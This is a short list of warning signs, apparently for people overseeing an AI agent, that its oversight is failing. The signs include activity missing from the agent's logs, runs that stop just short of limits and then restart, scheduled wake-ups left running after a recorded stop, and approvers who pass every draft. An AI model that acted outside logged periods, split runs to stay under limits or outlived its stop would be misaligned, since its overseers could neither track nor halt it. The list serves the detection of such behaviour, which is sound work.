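- The credential issuer's records or the model supplier's bill show activity at times when the agent's log shows none.
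- Runs often end just before they reach a limit, and new runs on the same task start soon afterwards.
- Staff record a stop as complete while the next wake-up is still scheduled or the credential will renew in the morning.
- The person who approves the agent's drafts spends a few seconds on each and never rejects one.
- Investigations keep tracing incidents to something that happened outside the active period, such as a change to the agent's instructions the night before.
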